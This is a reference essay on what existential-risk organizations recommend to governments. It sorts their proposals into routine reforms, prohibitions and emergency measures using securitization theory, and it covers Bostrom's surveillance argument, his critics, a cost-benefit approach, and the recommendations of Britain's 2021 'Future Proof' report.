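# What Existential-Risk Organizations Recommend to Governments

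## The organizations, and how to tell an emergency measure from a routine reform

Existential-risk organizations are research centres, policy institutes and campaign groups that work to reduce the risk of human extinction or global catastrophe. Most of them appeared after 2000. Their published advice to governments ranges from creating a new post for a senior official to banning some kinds of artificial intelligence worldwide. Some scholars of international relations worry that a government that believes its people face extinction may feel entitled to suspend ordinary politics. How far this worry applies depends on what each organization recommends.

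The organizations use three terms for the harms that concern them. "Existential risk" usually has the meaning the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it, a risk that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential (quoted in Hobson and Corry, 2023, *Existential security*). This includes a world in which people survive forever under an inescapable tyranny. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* gives a narrower definition that mentions only the existence of the species. A "global catastrophic risk" is a risk of very great loss of life or value across the world, from which recovery may be possible. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe, and it would be existential if it left no survivors. British policy reports use "extreme risk" for both kinds of risk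 and, in practice, for milder events too. For example, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) refers to preparing for "the next extreme risk event" after Covid-19.

### Which bodies count

In this report, an existential-risk organization is one whose stated purpose is to reduce existential or global catastrophic risk. This definition excludes AI companies, government agencies, and general think tanks that work on the same hazards among many others.

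University centres advise governments, but their main work is research. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. CSER's *About us* gives its aim as reducing the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. By the institute's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew the last staff contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

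Policy institutes write for officials. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) works from Whitehall, London's government quarter, and currently focuses on AI and biotechnology. Its *About* page likens resilience to an insurance policy and places nuclear weapons and extreme climate impacts outside that focus. In the United States, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011 after meeting at a conference of risk analysts. GCRI studies events that could significantly harm or destroy civilization on a global scale. Global Shield is newer and does advocacy. In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, its co-founder Rumtin Sepasspour argues for an "all-hazards" approach, in which governments look for policies that reduce several catastrophic risks at once.

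Campaigning organizations try to persuade legislators and the public. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* states its mission as steering powerful technologies away from "extreme, large-scale risks", and names AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology. ControlAI works only on AI. Its *About Us* describes a non-profit that drafts bills for Britain and the United States, and it wants legislation to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, spent most of its history on technical research into keeping such systems under control before it began campaigning.

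Legal form may explain part of the difference in output. ControlAI's American arm has 501(c)(4) tax status, which lets a non-profit make lobbying its main activity. GCRI works under a 501(c)(3) charity, which can lobby only as a minor part of its work.

These eight organizations are not fully independent of one another. *Future Proof* has eleven authors, who came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Cambridge centre and the Oxford institute. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. GCRI paid for Sepasspour's all-hazards report. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* lists him among the witnesses at Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk, along with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. When several of these organizations recommend the same thing, their agreement is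 therefore weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected organizations.

### Securitization

Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others of the "Copenhagen School" developed the theory behind the worry about emergency politics from the late 1980s. It starts from the observation that saying something can be an act, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise." Wæver applied this idea to the word "security" in *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He argued that an official who calls some development a security problem claims a "special right" to use whatever means will block it, and that the state and its elites ultimately decide how far that right extends. People in power can therefore use the word to gain control over an issue, and Wæver found it hard to see how anyone could prevent this.

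The full statement came in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A securitization, on their account, has these parts:

- a speaker, whom they call the securitizing actor;
- a valued thing under threat, the "referent object", which may be a state but may also be a nation's identity, an economy or a habitat;
- a claim that something threatens the survival of that object;
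- an audience that accepts the claim;
- measures that break rules which would otherwise bind the people taking them.

Without the audience's acceptance, there is only an attempt at securitization, called a "securitizing move". The theory covers more than war. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors in which the three authors looked for securitization: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. According to E-International Relations' summary, the Copenhagen School viewed even successful securitization negatively, as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics.

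In the Copenhagen theory, an "existential threat" is a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker is defending. A government could describe a currency crisis as an existential threat in this sense, though nobody would consider it an existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

The Iraq war illustrates both the theory and a difficulty with it. In 2003 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, was the speaker and Iraq was the threat. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory, recounts a study by Roe, who found that Blair failed to win the moral support of the public but won the formal agreement of Parliament. Whether the audience accepted the claim therefore depends on which audience one means. The 1998 criterion gives little help. It requires the argument to gain enough "resonance" to make it possible to justify emergency measures, and several scholars have complained that nobody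 can tell when that has happened. Jackson proposed looking for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees.

It is also unclear what a securitization must lead to before it counts as successful. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, on which a successful securitization serves to "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". On that wording, a securitization can succeed even if the government does nothing unusual, because it only has to enable a call for such measures.

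### Riskification

Olaf Corry thought that the theory, or at least its readers, failed to separate two kinds of politics. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes talk of threats, which concerns direct causes of harm, from talk of risks, which concerns the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term precaution and management. Corry called the second process riskification and gave it its own rules, with "its own advantages and dangers". He disagreed with writers who had suggested that risk was simply the new security, a way to make exceptional measures permanent and to aim them at hypothetical dangers. His test case was climate change, which other scholars had described as securitized.

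An official who sees an engineered pathogen as a threat wants to find the group that plans to release it and wants the powers to stop them. An official who sees it as a risk asks why such a release is possible at all, finds careless laboratories and low vaccine supplies, and spends years improving both without having a particular enemy in mind. One danger of the second approach is that precaution has no natural stopping point, so the official can never quite say the job is done, as the first official can. In 2023, Corry himself, writing with Tom Hobson, made a version of this criticism of the study of existential risk.

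Securitization and riskification are not enough to sort the organizations, because both ideas describe how people present an issue. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, with its insurance policy, sounds like riskification, and ControlAI, with its talk of extinction, sounds like securitization. But the presentation of a recommendation does not determine what a government would do if it agreed. An organization can demand a feasibility study in apocalyptic language or propose sweeping powers in the flat prose of a risk manager. Most recommendations also have not yet had an audience that accepted or refused them, so the central condition of securitization, acceptance by an audience, often cannot be applied.

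### Five questions and four classes

The test for sorting recommendations is this reference's own. It takes from the Copenhagen School the concern with broken rules and leaves the audience aside. For each measure that an organization recommends, there are five questions:

1. Does it compel anyone to do something, or forbid it?
2. Does it set aside ordinary law, or review by courts or the legislature?
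3. Does an emergency trigger it, and does it lapse?
4. Does it ban a whole activity?
5. Does it allow force against states that have not consented?

Four classes follow from the answers. A measure that allows force against a state that has not consented is an *exceptional measure*, even if it also fits another class. A measure that sets aside rights, law or procedure that would otherwise bind the government is also exceptional, unless it is a *contingent emergency power*. A statute lays down such a power in advance, only a defined emergency can trigger it, and it stays subject to limits and review. Where ordinary law stays in force, a measure that bans a whole activity is a *prohibition*, whether by statute or by treaty. Any other measure is *routine reform*: an office, a budget, a plan, a study, a standard or a regulation that a government makes and reviews through ordinary procedure.

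The question about compulsion is included because the label "routine" does not show the difference between a risk study, which obliges nobody outside government, and a licensing rule that can close a business. The answer does not affect whether a measure is classed as emergency or routine.

Four familiar measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Compels or forbids? | Sets aside law or review? | Emergency trigger and lapse? | Bans a whole activity? | Force against non-consenting states? | Class |
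|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine stockpile | No | No | No | No | No | Routine reform |
| Regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | Yes | Some law; review remains | Yes | No | No | Contingent emergency power |
| Phase-out of CFCs | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Prohibition |
| Detention without legal authority | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | No | No | Exceptional measure |

The vaccine stockpile is easy to classify as a routine reform. A health ministry buys the doses out of its budget, and auditors and legislators can ask what it paid. Although the doses are for an emergency, buying them doesn't require emergency powers. An order that everyone take the vaccine would be a separate measure and would need its own assessment.

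The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is more carefully drafted. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to its security. The regulations must be necessary and the need urgent. They can forbid movement, requisition property, and even disapply or modify an Act of Parliament, which on its face is what the Copenhagen School had in mind. But their limits keep them in the contingent class. They lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven if Parliament does not approve them, though ministers may make new ones. Courts can strike them down. They cannot ban strikes or impose military service, and they cannot amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself. The bar on amending Part 2 seems the most telling limit, because it prevents ministers from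 using the power to remove the conditions on it.

CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later revisions, industrial countries ended production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with narrow exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. States joined by ratifying the protocol and passed ordinary laws to carry out their obligations. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which puts pressure on states that have not consented but does not involve force.

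Detention without legal authority means that officials hold a person without a statute, warrant or court order. A minister may plead an emergency, and the detention may turn out to be short, but no rule required either in advance. Britain's response to the attacks of September 2001 is harder to classify. Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, and the government formally departed from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights to do so. This belongs with the exceptional measures because it took away a basic right and set no limit on how long a person could be held. But it also had features of a contingent power, since it rested on a statute, Parliament had to renew it, and the courts could still hear challenges. The Law Lords ruled against the scheme in 2004. Someone who gave more weight to the renewals could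 reasonably disagree with this classification.

Existential-risk organizations can make recommendations about emergency powers without recommending new ones. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025) describes what the government calls "last resort" powers in Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act of 2018. The government may use them when a serious incident has affected critical infrastructure, or is likely to, and carries a material risk of seriously prejudicing the country's stability, defence or security. It may then demand information, give binding directions, or, if the prime minister and the defence minister agree, ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, to intervene directly. Global Shield Australia asked for clearer guidance on these powers, regular exercises, and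 published criteria for their use, all of which are routine reforms.

Another of its requests is less clearly an emergency measure. Global Shield Australia also wanted thresholds for "proactive" use, early in a crisis or before it, arguing that AI failures may move too fast for a later response. The argument is sensible, but it would make the power less strictly contingent, because the trigger would rest more on a forecast and less on an event that everyone can see.

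### Where the test gives out

The test classifies a measure by its content, not by how an organization describes it or what a later government does with it. A routine measure can still do harm. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen compared an American government system for detecting network intrusions with parts of Prevent, the British counter-terrorism programme, and described the profiling and governing of risk as the default mode of security governance. Officials can run such programmes for years without declaring an emergency, and a person whom one singles out may find it more intrusive than a month-long curfew.

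Bans are the hardest measures to classify, because whether one stops "a whole activity" depends on how the activity is described. The Montreal Protocol ended the manufacture of one family of chemicals, and people went on making refrigerators with substitutes. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence might see it the same way, arguing that useful AI would continue without it, while an AI company might see the ban as the end of its main line of research. A moratorium with a fixed end date is also hard to classify, because it expires like an emergency power but can begin without an emergency. A licensing scheme is formally a regulation, but it has the effect of a ban if the regulator never grants a licence.

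A ban's enforcement clause can belong to a different class from the rest of the ban. A treaty that binds only the states that sign it is a prohibition. A clause allowing its members to bomb a facility in a country that had refused to sign would be an exceptional measure, though the rest of the treaty would still be a prohibition.

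## The academic argument over existential risk and emergency politics

Scholars who fear that talk of existential risk invites emergency politics mostly cite academic papers and seldom cite the reports that organizations send to ministers. Their main example is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which he wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute. It describes a worldwide system of surveillance in alarming detail. Critics say Bostrom recommends this system, but the paper does not.

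### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and points out that people cannot un-invent things.

His main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. A government that learned of this could close its physics departments, but some of the students would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. It could confiscate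 glass, but fragments would remain in the countryside for years. Very few people want to destroy a city, but a large population could still include hundreds who do.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot watch their populations closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives. Most act largely out of ordinary self-interest, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as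 bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade, a threshold far short of existential catastrophe.

Easily made weapons are only one way the world could be vulnerable. A new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first. Millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as would happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. An experiment might also go wrong through bad luck.

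Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize such a world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition, though he favours holding back particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium. He estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilization, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a three-order range and 5 per cent of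 a six-order range.

That leaves policing and governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send police or a drone. Software also blurs intimate body parts, and the officers are monitored by software and human overseers. He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 a person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP.

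Global governance would deal with states that declined to take part. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to install the necessary controls would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists.

### How far the endorsement goes

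Readers can easily take all this as a proposal because of a box of policy implications at the front of the paper. According to the box, a civilization "would need" real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons of mass destruction. In some scenarios, the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents the weapon.

But the argument is conditional. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason to favour surveillance and global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He mentions that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government committed to a bad ideology might never permit the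 experiments that would show people a better way. He admits that he hardly discusses these objections and offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He claims only that anyone weighing up such policies should look on them more favourably than before, which falls well short of endorsing them.

Two passages come closer to advice. In one, Bostrom suggests that it may be feasible to build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, because a laboratory's published result might give only hours or days of warning, which is too little time to build one. He concedes that even a dormant system might make oppression more likely. Whether the system would be a contingent emergency power depends on who could switch it on, for what purpose, and for how long. With only hours of warning, a court or legislature would probably have to review the decision afterwards.

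In the other passage, he writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be theoretically satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on the rest of the world in a sufficiently dire emergency. A policy of doing so would be an exceptional measure. Here too he describes what would satisfy the hypothesis and leaves open whether anyone should want it. His box of policy implications also includes routine reforms, such as background checks on staff in some biological laboratories and licences for amateur biologists.

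### Exceptional measures as a programme

Nathan Sears's *Existential Security* (2020) proposed a framework for security policy centered on the survival of humanity. It focused on dangers of human origin that could cause the collapse of civilization or even human extinction. Sears thought that the existing frameworks, "human security" and "national security", could not cope with these dangers, and he warned that treating the dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

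Sears took the logic of this framework from the Copenhagen School, whose theory of securitization describes how a claim about survival comes to justify breaking rules. According to Hobson and Corry, he turned that description into a guide for policymakers, who should recognize the threats to humanity and identify the exceptional measures needed to secure it. This was an odd use of the theory, because Wæver had set out the logic of security partly to caution scholars who wanted to apply the word "security" to poverty or the environment without asking how this would change the politics of those subjects.

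Sears openly accepted exceptional measures, while Bostrom hedged. But Sears's framework does not specify which actions a government should take. "Exceptional" can describe the scale of an effort, such as wartime levels of spending, or an exemption from the law. Only the exemption would be an exceptional measure in the narrow sense, and a government could adopt Sears's priorities without it. Other academics have continued the programme. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies it to nuclear weapons and treats humanity as a single group worthy of collective survival.

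### Critics inside the field

The best-known critique came from within the organizations. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Bostrom did, and Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that the moral and empirical assumptions behind much of the field "might be particularly vulnerable to securitization and misuse". They published a later version as a book chapter in 2024.

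Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in exploring posthuman ways of living, and total utilitarians seek the greatest total well-being regardless of who enjoys it. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Together, these views make the stakes enormous. Cremer and Kemp quote an argument in which Bostrom supposes a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people will come to exist. The expected number of people is then 10^52, so cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^32 lives. (Bostrom's wording gives a much lower figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives, but the argument does not depend on the difference.) Cremer and Kemp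 say that if survival is worth so much, almost any action that seems to improve the odds can look justified.

Cremer and Kemp also use history to argue that a response to danger may itself cause harm, which they call "response risk". Governments in a crisis tend to use emergency powers to reassert their authority, a tendency they call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where the executive had used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This suggests that emergency powers can do harm, but a government may also use more of them because its response is already failing. Cremer and Kemp's closest precedent is the nuclear bomb, which led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch an attack and to build up unprecedented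 military secrecy. This is good evidence of how governments respond to a threat to survival, but weaker evidence about existential-risk organizations, since American officials did these things decades before the field existed.

They argue against mass surveillance in particular, saying there is little or no evidence that it has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that create the worst hazards often run the surveillance themselves. Bostrom partly agrees. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help when the danger comes from states, and thinks it could worsen conflict between them.

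Cremer and Kemp are less reliable when they describe Bostrom's argument. They call universal surveillance his "preferred solution", which is stronger than anything in his argument. They say he dismisses stopping certain technologies as "hardly realistic", but he uses those words about halting all invention. They also link the case for surveillance too closely to transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Because Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at 15 per cent of the population, a person could reject both and still find his hypothesis troubling.

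Their case is stronger on another passage, in which Bostrom imagines a state developing nanobots that could destroy the biosphere, outside any international control. He argues that the mere decision to go ahead "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", and that it could justify a pre-emptive violation of the state's sovereignty. Such a policy would be an exceptional measure, and the passage has few of the later paper's qualifications.

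Cremer and Kemp partly want more democracy in place of surveillance. Assemblies of ordinary citizens would deliberate on proposals to reduce risk, which would then need approval from a wider public. Although they criticise emergency politics, they also want governments to consider stopping dangerous technologies outright. They cite as a precedent the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon in Vietnam and seems to have curtailed further research. They fault *Future Proof*, the British report of 2021, for favouring research into safe AI over delaying or halting AI development.

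### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry object to an earlier step, the choice of "humanity" as the thing to protect. People who have spoken for humanity have often excluded some people from it, classing those they called savages with nature. Even when everyone is included, the word obscures that some people produce the dangers and others bear them. Whoever defines humanity also tends to decide how to defend it, and they fear that the result would be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Bostrom's uncooperative state fits this worry. The rest of humanity overrides its citizens' constitutional right to privacy, and in practice enforcement would fall to whichever states were strong enough.

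They also object to treating distant risks as if they were threats, which combines the two kinds of politics that Corry had separated in 2012. An official who does this may claim the urgency of a threat and apply it to everything the risk affects, with no end date. Hobson and Corry see in this "an emerging politics of total risk-security". An example is the freedom tag, which everyone would wear all the time because anyone might one day be dangerous.

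The argument is conceptual and includes no case of a government that took emergency measures in the name of human survival. It leaves open whether existential security would lead to the collective measures needed against global dangers or would erode ordinary politics.

### A cost-benefit alternative

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley accept that longtermism could lead governments too far, and propose that governments do without it. The usual longtermist argument assumes that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if no future generations were born, which many people do not believe. A government that accepted the argument might also go too far, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would train to rebuild civilization. These burdens are mostly financial. Shulman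 and Thornley worry less about a government that ignores the law, which is the critics' concern, than about one that spends far beyond what its citizens would accept.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention. The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It takes its probabilities for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade.

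They then estimate the cost of measures for the United States, including vaccine research, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research into AI safety. The total is $319.6 billion over ten years, but they allow for $400 billion. They assume that together the measures would cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion.

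| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit arrives after ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The $7 million is the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of a statistical life, which officials derive from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. The 7 per cent discount rate is the highest that American regulators apply. Even with these cautious assumptions, the benefit comfortably exceeds the cost. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would belong to Americans alive today, so the measures are worth $517 billion without counting future generations. With a cut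 of 0.5 points and less cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley put the ratio of benefit to cost above 20.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the measures would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and to grant that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They find this plausible but do not derive it from data. The measures would break even at a cut of about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error. But Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can check Ord's probabilities, which affect how plausible the assumed cut is. A cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the risk if the true risk were 1.85 per cent per decade, but more than half of it if the true risk were a tenth as large.

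The calculation also treats the measures as a package, so it does not show that each one is worth funding. It leaves out lives saved in other countries and the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, both of which would strengthen the case. Shulman and Thornley's separate argument for the pandemic measures seems firmer, because it does not require guessing the probability of an unprecedented event. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost.

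The calculation also omits response risk, the risk that a measure might backfire, although the paper acknowledges that experts disagree about how the nuclear proposals would work out. The calculation counts only financial costs.

That last omission matters because the arithmetic does not rule out drastic measures, even though most of those on the list are routine reforms, with a few prohibitions such as bringing the nuclear test-ban treaty into force. At Bostrom's hypothetical price of $140 a year, freedom tags for 330 million Americans would cost $462 billion over a decade. If they also cut the risk by 0.1 points, they would pass the same test. A fuller analysis would subtract what people would pay not to be watched, which might well reverse the result, but someone would have to estimate that amount.

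Shulman and Thornley's second safeguard is that a policy must be democratically acceptable, meaning that a democratic government could adopt and keep it. Cremer and Kemp's assemblies rest on a similar trust in the public. But Bostrom predicts that if a few major cities were destroyed, there would be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Britain's Parliament voted for indefinite detention in 2001 after an attack on another country. Cremer and Kemp reply that mass panic is a myth and that elites are the ones who panic in disasters. They may be right, but the citizens in Bostrom's example could support the policy without panicking, because they would have good reason to be afraid.

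### From theory to advice

An organization can accept a theoretical argument for extreme measures without recommending them. Getting from Bostrom's hypothesis to a recommendation requires judging how likely the hypothesis is, how likely the surveillance is to end in tyranny, and whether anything less would be enough. Someone could take the hypothesis seriously and still decide against recommending surveillance on any of these grounds. An institute also does not necessarily share the views of its staff. Bostrom and Cremer both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and their views conflicted.

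It still matters why an organization doesn't recommend more extreme policies. Shulman and Thornley give longtermists several reasons to keep to cost-benefit analysis. One is that it would reduce risk almost as much as a more extreme policy, because each measure against a danger leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Halving the first chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the second removes only a quarter of a point. Another reason is that a more extreme policy would fail politically. An organization with only this reason might press for more in private, or wait for a sympathetic minister.

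They anticipate that suspicion and reject the strategy. They say longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences and should not ask governments to go beyond them, even in private. Longtermists may still try to persuade the public to value the far future more. If each American became willing to give $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges, which would help civilization recover but save few people now alive. This is a reasonable bargain, but publishing it in a philosophy paper does not oblige anyone to keep it.

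A critic could therefore reply that the organizations publish moderate advice because governments are more likely to consider it, and that the theory behind the advice is a better guide to what the organizations want. Testing this claim requires evidence other than the moderation itself, because no organization could ever clear itself if mild advice were taken as proof of concealment and bold advice as proof of the danger.

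An internal strategy document or private briefing with greater demands than the public report would be good evidence. So would demands that grew whenever politicians became more receptive, without any news about the risk. The second pattern is hard to establish for AI, because the systems have become more capable in the same years that politicians have become more interested.

How an organization treats safeguards may be more telling. An organization that privately wanted a standing system of control would have reason to resist expiry dates, narrow triggers and court review, or to promote a small scheme that made sense only as the first stage of a larger one. Global Shield Australia asked its government to publish criteria for using "last resort" powers, which is evidence against such a motive, although it also wanted those powers to be available earlier in a crisis, which is slight evidence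 for one.

Cremer and Kemp's version of the argument does not depend on this concealment. They say that most people who hold techno-utopian views have no wish to justify atrocities, and they compare the danger to Stalin's use of Marx. Evidence for their version would come from the conduct of governments, for example a minister who cited the danger of human extinction to suspend a law or keep a decision away from the courts.

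## A chief risk officer for Britain: the "Future Proof" report of 2021

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Future Proof* in June 2021, ahead of a government spending review. Ord and colleagues gave ministers 19 recommendations to act on within twelve months and attached prices to ten of them. They concentrated on biosecurity and AI because they thought nuclear weapons and climate change already received much more attention. They also proposed changes to how the government manages risk and funds research.

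The report's language is dramatic. It opens by quoting Winston Churchill on preventing "the supreme catastrophe", compares the end of the pandemic to 1945, and includes Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Most of its recommendations are modest by comparison, and would have the government set up small teams of civil servants, pay for research or change official guidance.

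### The nineteen recommendations

The prices below come from the report's own summary. The classes follow from the five questions about compulsion, law, emergencies, bans and force.

| Item | Recommendation | Cost | Compels or forbids? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity 1 | One body answerable for all biological threats | £1m a year | No | Routine reform |
| Biosecurity 2 | Prize for clinical metagenomics | £3m once | No | Routine reform |
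| Biosecurity 3 | Biosecurity Leadership Council and liaison officer | £1m a year | No | Routine reform |
| Biosecurity 4 | Screening of all DNA synthesis, and regulation of the machines | Not given | Yes, companies | Routine reform |
| AI 1 | Tracking and forecasting of AI progress | £600,000 a year | No | Routine reform |
| AI 2 | More technical AI experts in government | £1.5m a year | No | Routine reform |
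| AI 3 | No AI in nuclear command systems | Not given | Yes, governments | Prohibition |
| AI 4 | Lifelong stress-testing of computer and AI systems | £200,000 a year | No | Routine reform |
| AI 5 | New official definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Not given | No | Routine reform |
| Risk management 1 | Better risk assessment, three lines of defence, chief risk officer | £8.3m a year | No | Routine reform |
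| Risk management 2 | British leadership on global resilience, including a treaty | Not given | Possibly, through the treaty | Routine reform |
| Risk management 3 | A "red team" to test the government's plans | £800,000 a year | No | Routine reform |
| Risk management 4 | Lower Treasury discount rate | Not given | No | Routine reform |
| Risk management 5 | Defence Software Safety Authority | £5m a year | Yes, the Ministry of Defence | Routine reform |
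| Risk management 6 | Study of the electricity grid's resilience | Not given | No | Routine reform |
| Research 1 | Free computing for AI safety and socially beneficial AI | £35m a year | No | Routine reform |
| Research 2 | More AI safety research | Not given | No | Routine reform |
| Research 3 | More applied biosecurity research | Not given | No | Routine reform |
| Research 4 | Better long-term forecasting and planning | Not given | No | Routine reform |

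Eighteen of the recommendations are routine reforms and one is a prohibition. None is a contingent emergency power or an exceptional measure.

The prohibition is on using AI in the systems that control and launch a government's nuclear weapons. Ord and colleagues thought that automating these systems would raise the risk of an accidental launch without a matching benefit. They wanted the Ministry of Defence to work out how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of them, then make the promise and seek an international agreement. At first the ban would bind only the government that adopted it, so one could reasonably call it a procurement rule instead, in which case all 19 would be routine.

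The treaty is also hard to classify. The barrister Guglielmo Verdirame had proposed a Treaty on Risks to the Future of Humanity, supported by United Nations Security Council resolutions, which can bind even states that never signed the treaty. "Future Proof" endorsed the idea but did not specify what the treaty would require. The proposal counts as routine here because it included neither a ban nor the use of force, though a detailed draft might not count as routine.

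Only the DNA measure clearly compels private businesses. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check orders for dangerous pathogens. "Future Proof" comes closest to proposing emergency powers when it criticises Britain's pandemic influenza plan for not providing for a lockdown. But planning for a lockdown would not have needed a new power, since ministers imposed the 2020 lockdowns largely under existing public health law.

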